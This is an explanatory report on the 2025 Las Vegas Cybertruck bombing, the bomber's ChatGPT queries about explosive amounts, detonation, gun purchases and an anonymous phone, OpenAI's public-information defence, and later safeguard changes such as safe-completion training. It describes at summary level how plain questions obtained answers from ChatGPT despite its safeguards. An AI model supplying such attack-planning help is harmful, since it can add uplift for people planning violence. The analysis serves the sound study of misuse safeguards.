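# The Las Vegas Cybertruck bombing and the debate over ChatGPT's misuse safeguards

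## The explosion and what police found in the ChatGPT logs

On the morning of 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an active-duty US Army soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas just before it exploded. No one else died. Six days later, the Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department announced that he had used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, while planning the attack. The sheriff called it the first such case he knew of in the United States. Writers on security and AI still cite it when they argue about how chatbots should handle questions that could help someone do harm.

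ChatGPT answers typed questions in ordinary language using a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. OpenAI trains the model further to shape its behavior, including to refuse some requests. Refusal is one kind of misuse safeguard, which means any measure meant to stop people from using an AI system to do harm. Another is a company's review of its users' accounts. Refusal works well when a user states a harmful purpose. It works much less well for dual-use questions, which most people ask for lawful reasons and only a few ask in order to do harm. For example, nearly everyone who asks whether fireworks are legal in a given state wants to stay within the law, but the few who don't can use exactly the same words.

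### The attack

Livelsberger, 37, lived in Colorado Springs and was a master sergeant in the Special Forces, the Green Berets. ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025) reports that he had five Bronze Stars, one of them for valor, was on approved leave from Germany and had received mental health assistance over the previous year. He had no criminal history. Sheriff Kevin McMahill later said that Livelsberger's record made him what people would call "a military hero" (Katersky, Simpson and colleagues, 2025, *Mental health crisis led to NYE blast at Trump's Vegas hotel*). His training matters for OpenAI's defence because it affects how much a chatbot could have taught him.

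He asked ChatGPT his questions on 27 December 2024, five days before the explosion, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Police* (2025). The rest of the timeline comes mostly from a log on his phone, which Scripps News' *Investigators* summarises. He bought two guns on 27 December, picked up the truck and bought explosive material on the 28th, and bought more supplies on the 29th. On the 31st he wrote that he was committing to a different target, the glass walkway at the Grand Canyon in Arizona. Investigators do not know why he drove on to Las Vegas. He reached the hotel entrance at about 8:40 a.m. on 1 January.

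The blast caused minor injuries to seven people and virtually no damage to the hotel, according to an Associated Press story published by Michigan Public, *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025). Most of the damage was to the inside of the truck, 2 News reported. Accounts of the after-action report that police published in November 2025, a review of their own response, disagree on the number of injured. Bussey (2025), in *Questions grow about soldier's Tesla Cybertruck attack at Trump Las Vegas hotel*, and The Black Vault, a website that collects government documents, give six. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report urges changes after Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas* (2025) gives seven. None of the three explains the difference, but seven, the figure officials gave in January, is better supported.

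Within days, the FBI believed the bombing was probably a suicide. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reports that federal and Army investigators thought Livelsberger likely had post-traumatic stress disorder, and that family problems and personal grievances may have contributed. Reporters at a 3 January briefing heard that the bombing "ultimately appears to be a tragic case of suicide", according to Michigan Public's *The soldier who died in Cybertruck explosion wrote it was intended as* (2025). In his notes, Livelsberger called the explosion a stunt and a wake-up call for the country, and wrote that he meant to kill only himself.

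Some of the physical evidence does not fit that last claim. Kenny Cooper, of the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), told reporters that part of the truck's load pointed to "an attempt to weaponize the device", and that the result could have been much worse. In the after-action report, the police called the bombing a premeditated attack with the potential for mass casualties, though Bussey notes that they did not call it terrorism. These descriptions can all be true, because a man who intends to kill himself may also disregard the safety of people nearby, or even want to harm them.

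### The press conference of 7 January

The ChatGPT evidence became public on 7 January, when McMahill held a press conference with his assistant sheriff, Dori Koren, and FBI and ATF officials. Koren showed slides of questions that Livelsberger had typed into ChatGPT. McMahill said police had "clear evidence" that Livelsberger had used it to help plan the attack.

Two of Sheriff McMahill's remarks spread widely and lost some of their qualifications. One was that the case was "the first incident that I'm aware of on U.S. soil" in which ChatGPT had helped someone "build a particular device". He was speaking only about US cases he knew of, but by September 2026 Breaking Defense (2026) had attributed to law enforcement the broader claim that nobody was known to have built a bomb with ChatGPT's help before, without mentioning US soil. Nothing suggests that McMahill or anyone else had searched for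 earlier cases.

McMahill also called ChatGPT a "game changer". Fox News' *Las Vegas police, FBI verify Cybertruck explosion subject's email to podcaster* has the fullest version of the remark: "I think the ChatGPT was a game changer for us here." He had just said that the episode was "instructive to us" and spoken of the department's readiness to release documents, so "for us" may refer to police work at least as much as to what the chatbot did for Livelsberger. In CBS News' version, he spoke more generally about AI changing the game in everybody's lives. Neither version is a finding that ChatGPT made the bomb possible or worse.

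According to Scripps News, McMahill was also asked whether an agency could have flagged the prompts, and he said he did not believe that capability existed. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT was used to plan Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel* similarly reported that he knew of no government oversight or tracking that could have picked them up. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported more broadly that he did not think the searches could have raised any flags, which could be read to mean that nobody could have noticed them. The two more specific accounts suggest he was talking only about government. Whether OpenAI could have noticed the prompts through its own account monitoring is a separate question, and a sheriff would not necessarily know the answer.

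### What he asked

The questions fall into four categories. The table draws on Koren's descriptions, as Fox News and ABC News reported them, and on the description of the slides in The Verge's *Las Vegas police release ChatGPT logs from the suspect* (2025). The last column gives a judgement of how each question would look to someone who hadn't seen the others.

| Category | What the questions concerned | How it looks alone |
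|---|---|---|
| Explosives | How much he would need, how fireworks compare with other explosives, what sets explosives off | Suspicious in part |
| Firearms and ammunition | Kinds of gun, the speed of certain rounds, firearms in relation to explosives | Ordinary, except where a question joins guns to explosives |
| Buying and legality | Where to buy guns, fireworks and explosive material on his route, and what state law allows | Ordinary |
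| Anonymity | How to buy a phone without giving identifying information | Ordinary |

The questions about amounts and about setting off explosives are the most likely to worry a reader who sees nothing else. Some caution is needed even here, because much of what the press printed is Koren's paraphrase. He said that Livelsberger was trying to work out the amount needed for "the explosion he was looking to cause", a phrase that includes a purpose the typed question may not have stated. There is also a lawful explanation for some of the questions that link guns to explosives. The Associated Press wrote that Livelsberger had looked for information on "explosive targets", meaning a product sold to target shooters and not places to attack, and people who use the product legally might well ask similar things.

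The questions about buying and legality would look suspicious to almost nobody. In the last week of December a great many Americans want to know whether they can set off fireworks. An anonymous phone appeals to criminals, but also to people hiding from a violent partner and to people who simply dislike being tracked. (Scripps News has Livelsberger asking how to buy a *firearm* anonymously. CBS News and Fox News both say a phone, one citing McMahill and the other Koren, and 2 News reports that he bought both guns legally, so "firearm" is probably a slip.)

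The questions look very different when taken together. A person who asks in one sitting about amounts of explosive, guns, places to buy both along a route, and an untraceable phone has given a fair outline of a plan. Tom's Hardware counted at least 17 prompts within an hour, in simple English and with none of the tricks people use to get round a chatbot's training. It does not say whether they belonged to a single conversation. This matters because a model can take account of earlier messages in the same conversation when deciding whether to refuse, but would not ordinarily have access to other conversations.

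### What the logs do not show

The slides showed Livelsberger's questions but not ChatGPT's answers. Tom's Hardware noted that the police had not released the full logs and that it was unclear whether any warning had appeared on his screen. The closest published account of the answers is OpenAI's statement the same day that they consisted of public information with warnings, but that is the company's description of its own product, not a transcript. The Verge tried the queries in ChatGPT that day and found that they still worked, so Livelsberger probably got answers to most of his questions. This doesn't establish what those answers were, because ChatGPT can give different replies to the same question.

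Fox News and ABC News reported Koren as saying that Livelsberger was trying to determine a particular fact about firearms, and ABC News quotes him calling this an "important component" of the inquiries. Tom's Hardware went further, writing that Koren had confirmed ChatGPT was instrumental because it had supplied that fact, which the plan needed. The other reports of the press conference do not support this. Koren's quoted remark shows that the question mattered to Livelsberger, but not that he received a correct answer or relied on it.

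The evidence from the device does not establish that ChatGPT's answers contributed to the explosion either. On 7 January the ATF still did not know what had started it, so there was no basis for saying that it began in a way ChatGPT had described. Cooper listed several possibilities and said that the source "cannot be confirmed or eliminated at this point in the investigation". Police did confirm that Livelsberger bought the kind of product he had asked about, the day after he asked. But Koren said that laboratory tests and purchase records showed it to be a different product from the one Livelsberger believed he was buying. The product also may have contributed little to the explosion. Officials described the explosion as a relatively slow burn rather than a high-explosive detonation, and Cooper could not say whether Livelsberger had chosen not to detonate the more powerful material in the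 truck or had tried and failed.

The order of events on 27 December is also uncertain. He questioned ChatGPT and bought the guns that day, but neither the Las Vegas Review-Journal nor Scripps News gives a time for either, so the answers may have guided the purchases or come after them. None of the published descriptions includes a question about the Trump hotel, which is unsurprising if he was still planning for Arizona four days later.

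The logs are good evidence of intent and planning, but weak evidence that ChatGPT helped "build" anything, as McMahill said it did. He may have had better evidence than the public has, since his investigators had the phone and had presumably read both sides of the conversation.

### The after-action report and the classified manifesto

The police published their 78-page after-action report on 3 November 2025. It deals mainly with the emergency response, and Bussey found few new details in it about the attack. The Las Vegas Review-Journal and 2 News describe recommendations on electric-vehicle fires, staffing, protective equipment and communication between agencies, but none on AI.

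The Black Vault's summary says that the department's forensics laboratory extracted Livelsberger's ChatGPT history, internet searches, encrypted notes and manifesto from one of two recovered iPhones, and that this material helped confirm he had acted alone. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reports that investigators obtained 62 search warrants and that police repeated their finding that he had used generative AI in his planning. Investigators could have compared his internet searches with what he asked ChatGPT, but neither summary describes such a comparison.

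The six-page manifesto came from his phone and is separate from the ChatGPT logs and the email he sent to a podcaster before the attack. On 7 January police were reviewing it with the Pentagon because parts might be classified, and they still had a laptop, a phone and a smartwatch to examine. "This investigation is far from over," McMahill said. Two days later the Defense Department classified the manifesto. The Black Vault reports that the order ended the local investigation and gave federal authorities full control, and that the police report gives no reason for the decision. McMahill had planned to discuss the document at another news conference but could not.

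None of these accounts reports that the Defense Department classified the ChatGPT logs. The practical effect was much the same, though, because the police, who had chosen to publish the questions, no longer had a case in which to publish ChatGPT's answers. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *What are they hiding?* (2025) recounts that when the newspaper asked for the manifesto, police replied that they no longer had legal possession of it. The paper's lawyer disputed that Nevada law let them withhold it on those grounds. The Defense Department closed the paper's federal request and referred it to the FBI, which acknowledged the request but gave no date for a decision.

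## OpenAI's reply and the dispute over publicly available information

On the day of the press conference, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois gave reporters a statement, which The Verge printed in full. In it, OpenAI expressed sadness and said that it designs its models to refuse harmful instructions, that ChatGPT had given Livelsberger information "already publicly available on the internet" and had also warned him against harmful or illegal activities, and that the company was helping the police. The public availability of the information became OpenAI's main defence, and most of the commentary that month was about whether it was a good one.

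### The four claims

The best evidence on how well OpenAI carried out the intention in its first claim comes from the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025). A reporter put Livelsberger's 22 questions to ChatGPT and got in-depth answers to 21. ChatGPT declined the other one, which combined ammunition and explosives, and cited OpenAI's usage policies. The low number of refusals is less troubling than it may seem because many of the questions were about shops and state law, which hardly anyone would want a chatbot to refuse. It is more worrying that ChatGPT presumably answered the questions about amounts of explosive.

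None of this establishes what happened on 27 December. The Verge tried the queries on 7 January and mentioned no refusal. The two results may differ by chance, because The Verge didn't try every question, or because OpenAI changed something in between.

The claim that the information was public is plausible, but nobody outside the company and the investigation could check it. The Verge judged that the information did not appear to be restricted and that most search methods would turn it up, though it doesn't describe running any searches. Andrew Maynard, an Arizona State University professor who studies how societies handle new technologies, told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that from what he could see there was "nothing there that he couldn't have found elsewhere". Both were judging from the questions put to ChatGPT. Lazzaro's Fortune column *Two misuses of popular AI tools spark the question*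 (2025) states as fact that ChatGPT's information came from the internet, but a few lines later says, more cautiously, that the public doesn't know what information ChatGPT provided.

OpenAI is the only source for the claim that ChatGPT gave warnings. Neither newsroom that put the same questions to ChatGPT mentions seeing any, although a reporter might not think a line about fireworks safety worth mentioning. Even if ChatGPT did give warnings, they are a weak defence against deliberate misuse. A warning helps someone who hasn't realised that something is dangerous or illegal, and Livelsberger was planning an explosion. Warnings specific to what he seemed to be planning would count against OpenAI, because they would mean that the model had detected signs of danger and answered anyway.

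Nobody has disputed the fourth claim. The slides that police showed are not evidence for it, since investigators had the ChatGPT history from Livelsberger's phone. SFist (2026), a San Francisco news site apparently drawing on a New York Times report, says that an OpenAI employee checked the logs for his planning only after the attack. That is consistent with helping the police, but it also means that nobody at OpenAI checked during the five days when doing so could have made a difference.

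There is no sign that OpenAI later reviewed the case, and the company did not answer when the Las Vegas Review-Journal asked whether it would change its policies. It did, however, repeat its January 2025 defence that the information was publicly available. In April 2026 Florida opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role in a shooting at Florida State University, and Schneider (2026), in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*, quotes another spokesperson, Kate Waters, saying that the chatbot had given factual answers "that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet".

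### The argument behind the defence

OpenAI did not explain why it matters that the information was public. The most natural way to fill in the reasoning is this:

1. Every fact ChatGPT gave Livelsberger was already public.
2. He could have got public facts from a search engine about as easily.
3. So ChatGPT gave him no uplift, meaning that he could do no more with it than with the other sources open to him.
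4. If an answer gives no uplift, then giving it is not a failure of the safeguards.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made nearly the same argument as OpenAI. Its spokesperson Josh Richman told Johns (2025), in *Bay Area experts divided on Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect's use*, that the EFF did not see how the case was a game changer, since search engines had offered such information for decades and public libraries for a century before that. David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology at Northern Illinois University, said in the Las Vegas Review-Journal that people could have asked the same question about the library three or four decades ago.

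Step 2 is the weak point because "public" covers everything from a shop's opening hours to a paper in a specialist journal, and a public fact can still be useless to the person who needs it. In *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), a Breaking Defense opinion piece, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, imagines militants who capture a Russian machine gun that none of them can operate. The manual is online, but it is in Russian and they read Bambara. A chatbot finds and translates it, and they learn to use the gun. The chatbot gives them a large uplift even though all the information was already public.

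Maynard's version of the defence avoids this problem. He said he would worry if ChatGPT had supplied hard-to-get information about building a biological weapon. His test is how hard the information is to get, which is a better test than whether it is public. By this test, Livelsberger's questions about fireworks law and where to buy things are not a concern, since a search engine handles those well. His questions about explosives are harder to judge, because the difficulty may lie in combining several facts correctly.

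### Whether Livelsberger needed the help

Livelsberger was unlikely to gain much from ChatGPT's information about explosives. He had spent nearly 20 years in the Special Forces, and The Irish Times' *Soldier's bomb in Tesla outside Trump hotel 'could have been more lethal'* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, says that every member of a Green Beret team gets explosives training and that many learn to build improvised bombs. He never held a formal explosives post. According to Nieberg (2025), in *Driver of Cybertruck in Las Vegas explosion was a Special Forces soldier*, he qualified in communications and later in intelligence, then became a team sergeant, the senior enlisted leader of a 12-man team. But a Green Beret who went on a mission with him in Afghanistan in 2019 told the New York Times that soldiers like him often have a sophisticated understanding of how bombs work. His colleagues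 suggested that he could have done far more harm if he had wanted to.

The ATF's Kenny Cooper was surprised for the same reason. He said the bomb's sophistication was "not what we would expect" from someone with that military experience. Nieberg reports that Cooper added it was too early to say whether Livelsberger had connected the parts in a sophisticated way. Cooper and the colleagues spoke several days before police disclosed the use of ChatGPT, so none of them was trying to excuse or blame a chatbot.

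This is good evidence that Livelsberger could have built *a* bomb without ChatGPT, but weaker evidence that he could have built this one without looking anything up. He used consumer products, which Army training presumably covers less well than military explosives, and it presumably doesn't cover state fireworks laws at all. He asked ChatGPT about things he didn't know or wanted to check, but he had five days, and a few more hours with a search engine would probably have answered the same questions.

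The bomb was crude, which could mean that ChatGPT's help was worth little. It could also mean that the bomber wanted a spectacle and never tried to build anything better. The Green Beret who had served with him said that everyone he had spoken to was wondering "whether he even intended to cause damage".

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, requires a but-for cause, something without which the harm would not have happened. *ChatGPT Reportedly Referenced During Las Vegas Cybertruck Explosion Planning*, the database's entry on the case, acknowledges that the bombing may not meet that standard and describes ChatGPT's role as apparently secondary. The editors included it because it was one of the first prominent cases to link generative AI to the planning of a high-profile attack. An automated classifier on the same page labels AI as the main cause,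 but that label is not useful evidence. The editors relied on the same press reports as everyone else, so their doubt is a sensible reading of those reports but adds no new evidence.

They were probably right. Still, help can provide uplift without being a but-for cause. It can make a plan quicker or more likely to work even when the person would have gone ahead without it.

### What a chatbot adds to a search

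Gunkel, who made the library comparison, also explained its limits. Someone using a search engine has to sort through a list of results and read documents to find the relevant part, while a chatbot replies directly. The Las Vegas Review-Journal got through all 22 questions in less than eight minutes. Nobody seems to have timed the same job with a search engine, but it would surely take longer. The time saved can't have mattered much to Livelsberger, because he consulted ChatGPT through the morning and early afternoon of 27 December, according to the AI Incident Database.

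Time matters more when someone might abandon a plan if researching it took an afternoon. Lazzaro makes this point about "friction", the technology industry's word for anything that slows a user down. Designers usually try to remove it, but she argues that a barrier to entry is sometimes a good thing. Her argument is persuasive about chatbots in general but fits Livelsberger badly. He bought guns, rented a truck and drove it across several states, so he would probably have been willing to read a few web pages too.

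A chatbot can also fit scattered facts to one person's situation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, acknowledges that much of the information useful for planning attacks is already online. In their view, the difference is that AI organises and personalises it faster and lets users work through problems by asking follow-up questions. They expect lower-level actors to become modestly more competent, but they don't expect a great rise in sophisticated attacks, because untrained people often fail through stress, inexperience or bad logistics, and AI can't remove those limits.

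Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessment practitioner in Vancouver, sees a larger effect. She told Mother Jones (2026) that vulnerable people can now produce in minutes "an action plan that they otherwise would have been incapable of assembling themselves". Another specialist, who has psychiatric expertise and spoke anonymously, said that getting technical information from a chatbot makes insecure people feel powerful. If so, the public-information defence overlooks an effect of the conversation itself, since a web page with the same facts can't respond to the reader. But these are impressions from confidential cases that nobody else can examine, and neither specialist was describing Livelsberger. The questions that police published were short requests for facts, and nothing in them suggests that he was confiding in the chatbot.

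To show how much better information can matter, Brobst compares the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, with the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which he counts as killing five. He concludes that "superior access to information" produced the deadlier attack. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because by his own account the Oklahoma City bombers learned partly from military training, which a chatbot can't easily supply and which Livelsberger already had.

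*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) calls AI's contribution "qualitatively different" from that of manuals, forums and videos, but notes that evidence of AI improving the outcome of attacks remains limited. It also notes that a plotter with a good plan still has to get materials, build something and deploy it without being caught. Better evidence is hard to get, as a case from India shows. According to CSIS, a May 2026 charge sheet reportedly says that a man accused over a bombing in Delhi used both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket. Even with the charge sheet, it is difficult to tell what ChatGPT added to what he learned from YouTube.

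### Skill and detection

Almost everyone who commented on the case in January 2025 treated uplift as a matter of knowledge. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, describes two ways AI could make bomb plots more dangerous. It could raise a plotter's technical skill above what other help would allow, and it could make the plotter harder to detect, either by giving good advice on avoiding capture or by removing the need to contact other people. GovAI's preliminary review of past cases found precedents for both. It also found that police foil a large fraction of bomb plots, which makes detection important, and the report suggests that AI safety tests may neglect it. The report is about future AI systems, so its findings may not fully apply to the ChatGPT of December 2024.

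The case that ChatGPT made Livelsberger more skilled looks weak. GovAI compares emerging AI abilities, such as troubleshooting and tailored guidance, with the mentoring that some plotters get from other terrorists online. Nothing public suggests that Livelsberger got that sort of help. He seems to have asked a series of factual questions, and he ended up with a different product from the one he thought he was buying, which a good mentor might have noticed.

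His question about an anonymous phone is the most relevant to detection, because he was asking how to leave less of a trace. Mother Jones reports that he used ChatGPT for feedback on evading surveillance by the authorities, which probably refers to the same question and overstates it. He had little detection to avoid, as CBS News reports that neither the FBI nor the Las Vegas police were aware of him before the explosion. It also reports that he believed people were following him, so he may have wanted the phone for reasons largely unrelated to the plan.

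The other way ChatGPT could have helped Livelsberger avoid detection, by sparing him from having to ask anyone, may fit the case better, though this is speculation. He knew plenty of people who understood explosives. The day after the bombing, hundreds of Green Berets were in private chat groups, where several discussed how much damage someone with their training could cause. If he had asked a friend about explosives and guns in the last week of December, while on leave and after months of mental health treatment, the friend might have wondered why. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues more generally that human mentors can give the same help as AI, but that talking to them risks detection.

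OpenAI's defenders make a good point that people can also use a search engine without anyone questioning their motives. If Livelsberger would otherwise have searched for the information, using ChatGPT didn't make his plan harder to notice. But a knowledgeable person might have wondered why he was asking, and chatbots will replace such people more often as they get better at answering the questions people now ask each other. Yet a chatbot company also has a written record of what its users ask, so OpenAI could have seen Livelsberger's plan if someone had been checking his chats.

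### Whether answering was a failure

Step 4 doesn't follow even if steps 1 to 3 are right and ChatGPT gave Livelsberger nothing he couldn't easily have found. OpenAI doesn't train a separate model for each user, so in the same context the model will tend to treat a question from a Green Beret much as it treats the same question from an angry teenager. Livelsberger's training is a reason to think the answers did little harm on this occasion, but not that answering was the right policy, since other people who ask will know far less than he did.

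The same reasoning gives OpenAI a better defence than the one it offered. A policy has to suit everyone who asks, and most people who ask about fireworks or target shooting are harmless. A refusal inconveniences all of them, while the occasional attacker can use a search engine instead. This defence seems right for most of Livelsberger's questions, and would hold even if ChatGPT had saved him some time. But it depends on how many people have lawful reasons for asking a question and how dangerous the answer is, and we can't determine either from the fact that the information is already publicly available.

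Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the most direct criticism of OpenAI, and it applies whether or not ChatGPT gave the bomber more help than public sources would have. She told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that some of the content was the kind "you want the model to just shut down". If OpenAI's models provide dangerous information against the company's wishes, she said, that is "bad in and of itself", because it suggests that the company's controls don't work. OpenAI could answer that it never meant its models to refuse these questions. Its usage policies forbid using ChatGPT to harm oneself or others, including by developing weapons, but a person can break that rule by asking questions that a model is right to answer.

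OpenAI's reply that the information was publicly available works for 21 of the questions, but not for the one ChatGPT refused when the newspaper tried it. If Livelsberger got an answer to that question on 27 December, either OpenAI's safeguard failed by the company's own standard or OpenAI tightened the standard afterwards. In both cases, it would be irrelevant that the answer was also on the internet. OpenAI could clear this up by saying how ChatGPT responded to him on that question.

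Other critics wanted the company to do more than refuse. Ahmed Banafa, a technology expert at San Jose State University, accepted in his interview with Johns that the information was available, but said that a question like this should raise a flag: "Either you block that information or you alert the authorities." This rule would be unworkable for single questions, because so many innocent people ask them, but it makes more sense for the whole series. Wendell Wallach, a bioethicist, was more concerned about accountability, and described a crime whose accomplices are either not human or are people whom the computer system shields from liability. "Accomplice" is a strong word for a company that, as far as anyone knows, was unaware of Livelsberger's plans, but Wallach is right that the public-information defence leaves nobody at OpenAI accountable for the choice to answer.

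Corynne McSherry, the EFF's legal director, thought the discussion was overblown. She told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that ChatGPT is a tool and that anxiety about it was distracting people from harder questions, such as why Livelsberger did what he did. She is probably right that the question of his motives matters more. Better chatbot safeguards would not have treated whatever drove him to suicide. But it is still reasonable to ask OpenAI about its product, since the company could do quite a lot to change it and very little about his health.

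The case did not surprise people who follow the subject. Wallach said it had been "only a matter of time", and the Counter Extremism Project's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism* notes that academics and policymakers had worried about extremists' use of AI for years. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Lazzaro that companies shouldn't wait for tragic incidents before taking precautions. In the same column, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the techniques for keeping AI systems safe "much too limited and brittle". Livelsberger used no tricks to get around the safeguards, and ChatGPT would answer nearly all of his questions for anybody, so Las Vegas is a poor illustration of Conitzer's point, though he may well be right.

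The commentators who cared most about uplift, like Maynard, tended to worry only about biological weapons. The history of terrorism gives some reason to worry about simpler weapons too. Byman and Subrahmanian write in the CSIS brief that terrorist groups are mostly conservative, adopting technology that is already cheap and widespread because a failed experiment costs them money and may expose them. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of attacks in the past decade. Livelsberger belonged to no such group, but he made similar choices, using shop-bought materials and a popular app. If most attackers go on like this, most of what they ask a chatbot will be easy to find elsewhere. OpenAI could then use its January 2025 defence in nearly every case, even when the attacker had no training and the help made a real difference.

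## How ChatGPT's safeguards have changed since January 2025

OpenAI can respond to a dangerous question by training the model to answer differently, reviewing the user's account, or telling the police. Its approach to all three has changed since the bombing, though it doesn't appear to have cited the bombing as a reason for any of the changes.

### What the model answers

In January 2025 OpenAI trained its models mainly to decide whether to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes the old policy on wrongdoing as effectively binary. The model refused outright if a request sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or looked too much like one that did, and otherwise answered in full. Its response therefore depended heavily on its guess about what the user wanted, and a user who gave no sign of bad intent could get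 a full answer.

The paper's opening example compares responses to two requests for the same technical details about setting off a material used in fireworks, one worded neutrally and the other a little more suspiciously. OpenAI's o3, trained to refuse in the old way, answered the neutral version in full and flatly refused the other. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with a new method, withheld the details even when the request was worded neutrally. It pointed the user to safety standards, manufacturers' data and licensed professionals, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so its answers are only a rough guide to what Livelsberger would have received.

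OpenAI calls the new method safe completion. It trains the model to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits, rather than simply choosing whether to answer or refuse.

Training has two stages. In the first, OpenAI takes a safety-related request, adds the written rules for that type of request, and has a model reason about the rules before it answers. Another model, which can also see the rules, filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the rules from the requests and trains the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to apply the rules from memory. It also learns to answer harmless questions fully, to give general guidance when the detail would be dangerous, and to decline, with a reason and some alternatives, when no part of the request is safe.

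The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, gets a score for each, and gradually shifts towards the kind that score well. One scoring model rates how safe an answer is (*s*) and how helpful it is (*h*), each from 0 to 1, and the reward is the two multiplied together:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A clear explanation or a useful alternative counts as helpful even if the model withholds what the user asked for. To use invented numbers, full instructions for something dangerous might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A perfectly safe general answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness gets a reward of 0.6, so training favours it over both. But an answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety gets 0.63, slightly more than the perfectly safe one, so the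 formula allows some trading of safety for helpfulness. How much this matters depends on how harshly OpenAI scores borderline answers.

OpenAI also changed its test for unsafe responses to "meaningful facilitation", which means that a response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. This is close to a test of how much a response helps someone do harm, rather than whether the information is public. The model may describe in general terms how car thieves work, for example, but may not give highly actionable help with a theft. If a user clearly states an intention to do harm, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else.

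Yuan and colleagues tested safe completion on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, with another model grading the responses. The version of GPT-5 they tested was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. Because those two models differ in many ways, the researchers also compared two models that differed only in safety training. The model trained with safe completion again did better on dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts, the two were about equally safe overall, though the safe-completion model did slightly worse on prompts about wrongdoing.

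Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's rules, then judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and GPT-5 gave half as many clearly unsafe answers. The method probably helps with dual-use questions, but OpenAI was testing its own product, and reviewers still found a tenth of GPT-5's answers unsafe or borderline unsafe.

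*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes making refusals more helpful by adding explanations and constructive alternatives, without changing which requests are refused.

Safe completion would have affected the answers to only some of the questions Livelsberger asked on 27 December. His questions about amounts of explosive and what sets explosives off would now be more likely to get a general answer, because ChatGPT is supposed to withhold the details even when the wording is innocent. His questions about shops, state law and an anonymous phone would probably still get full answers.

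### Conventional weapons

Brobst argues in Breaking Defense that AI companies pay too much attention to weapons of mass destruction and too little to ordinary attacks. He writes that the companies have hired specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, discussed those threats repeatedly in their risk reports and funded work on them, but have done relatively little about conventional weapons. Yet terrorists kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives. He cites as warnings the Las Vegas bombing and a study that found Boko Haram, a Nigeria-based extremist group, using AI to plan attacks and design explosive devices. He wants companies to consider how likely an attack is as well as how bad it would be, hire experts in conventional weapons and strengthen safeguards on questions about those weapons.

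OpenAI's rules cover conventional explosives as well as weapons of mass destruction. In *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026, OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. The models may discuss violence in answer to neutral questions but should leave out operational detail. But Brobst is complaining about effort as much as rules, and the safe-completion paper gives his complaint some support because its one detailed case study, with 620 prompts, is about biology, although its opening example is about fireworks.

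There is good reason to treat the two kinds of weapon differently. Very few people have a lawful need for detailed help with a biological weapon, and one mistake could kill a huge number of people. Far more people have lawful questions about guns and fireworks, and each refusal prevents much less harm on average. This justifies refusing those questions less often, but it doesn't justify doing little to find out how chatbots handle them.

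On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them. Constantin reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) that this applies whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and even when the detail is available elsewhere online. The change is hard to reconcile with the company's defence after Las Vegas, since OpenAI would have no reason to withhold these details if an answer were acceptable simply because the information was public. OpenAI may be more worried about imitation than about technical help, but either way it accepts that a chatbot can do harm by repeating public facts.

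The same announcement restricts practical information about weapons for teenagers, even if they show no sign of violent intent. That would not have affected Livelsberger, who was 37, and the rule on past attacks probably wouldn't have either, because none of his published questions concerns one. Another change might have affected him. ChatGPT will be more cautious about sharing information that someone could misuse when the user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI did not define a warning sign, so it is unclear whether a list of factual questions like his would count.

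### Account monitoring

It is unclear how closely OpenAI monitored accounts in January 2025, though nobody there seems to have checked Livelsberger's before the attack. By June 2025 an automated system was flagging accounts for violent content. That August, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that when it detects users planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team that can ban the users. It also admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and said it was researching how to make them work across multiple conversations.

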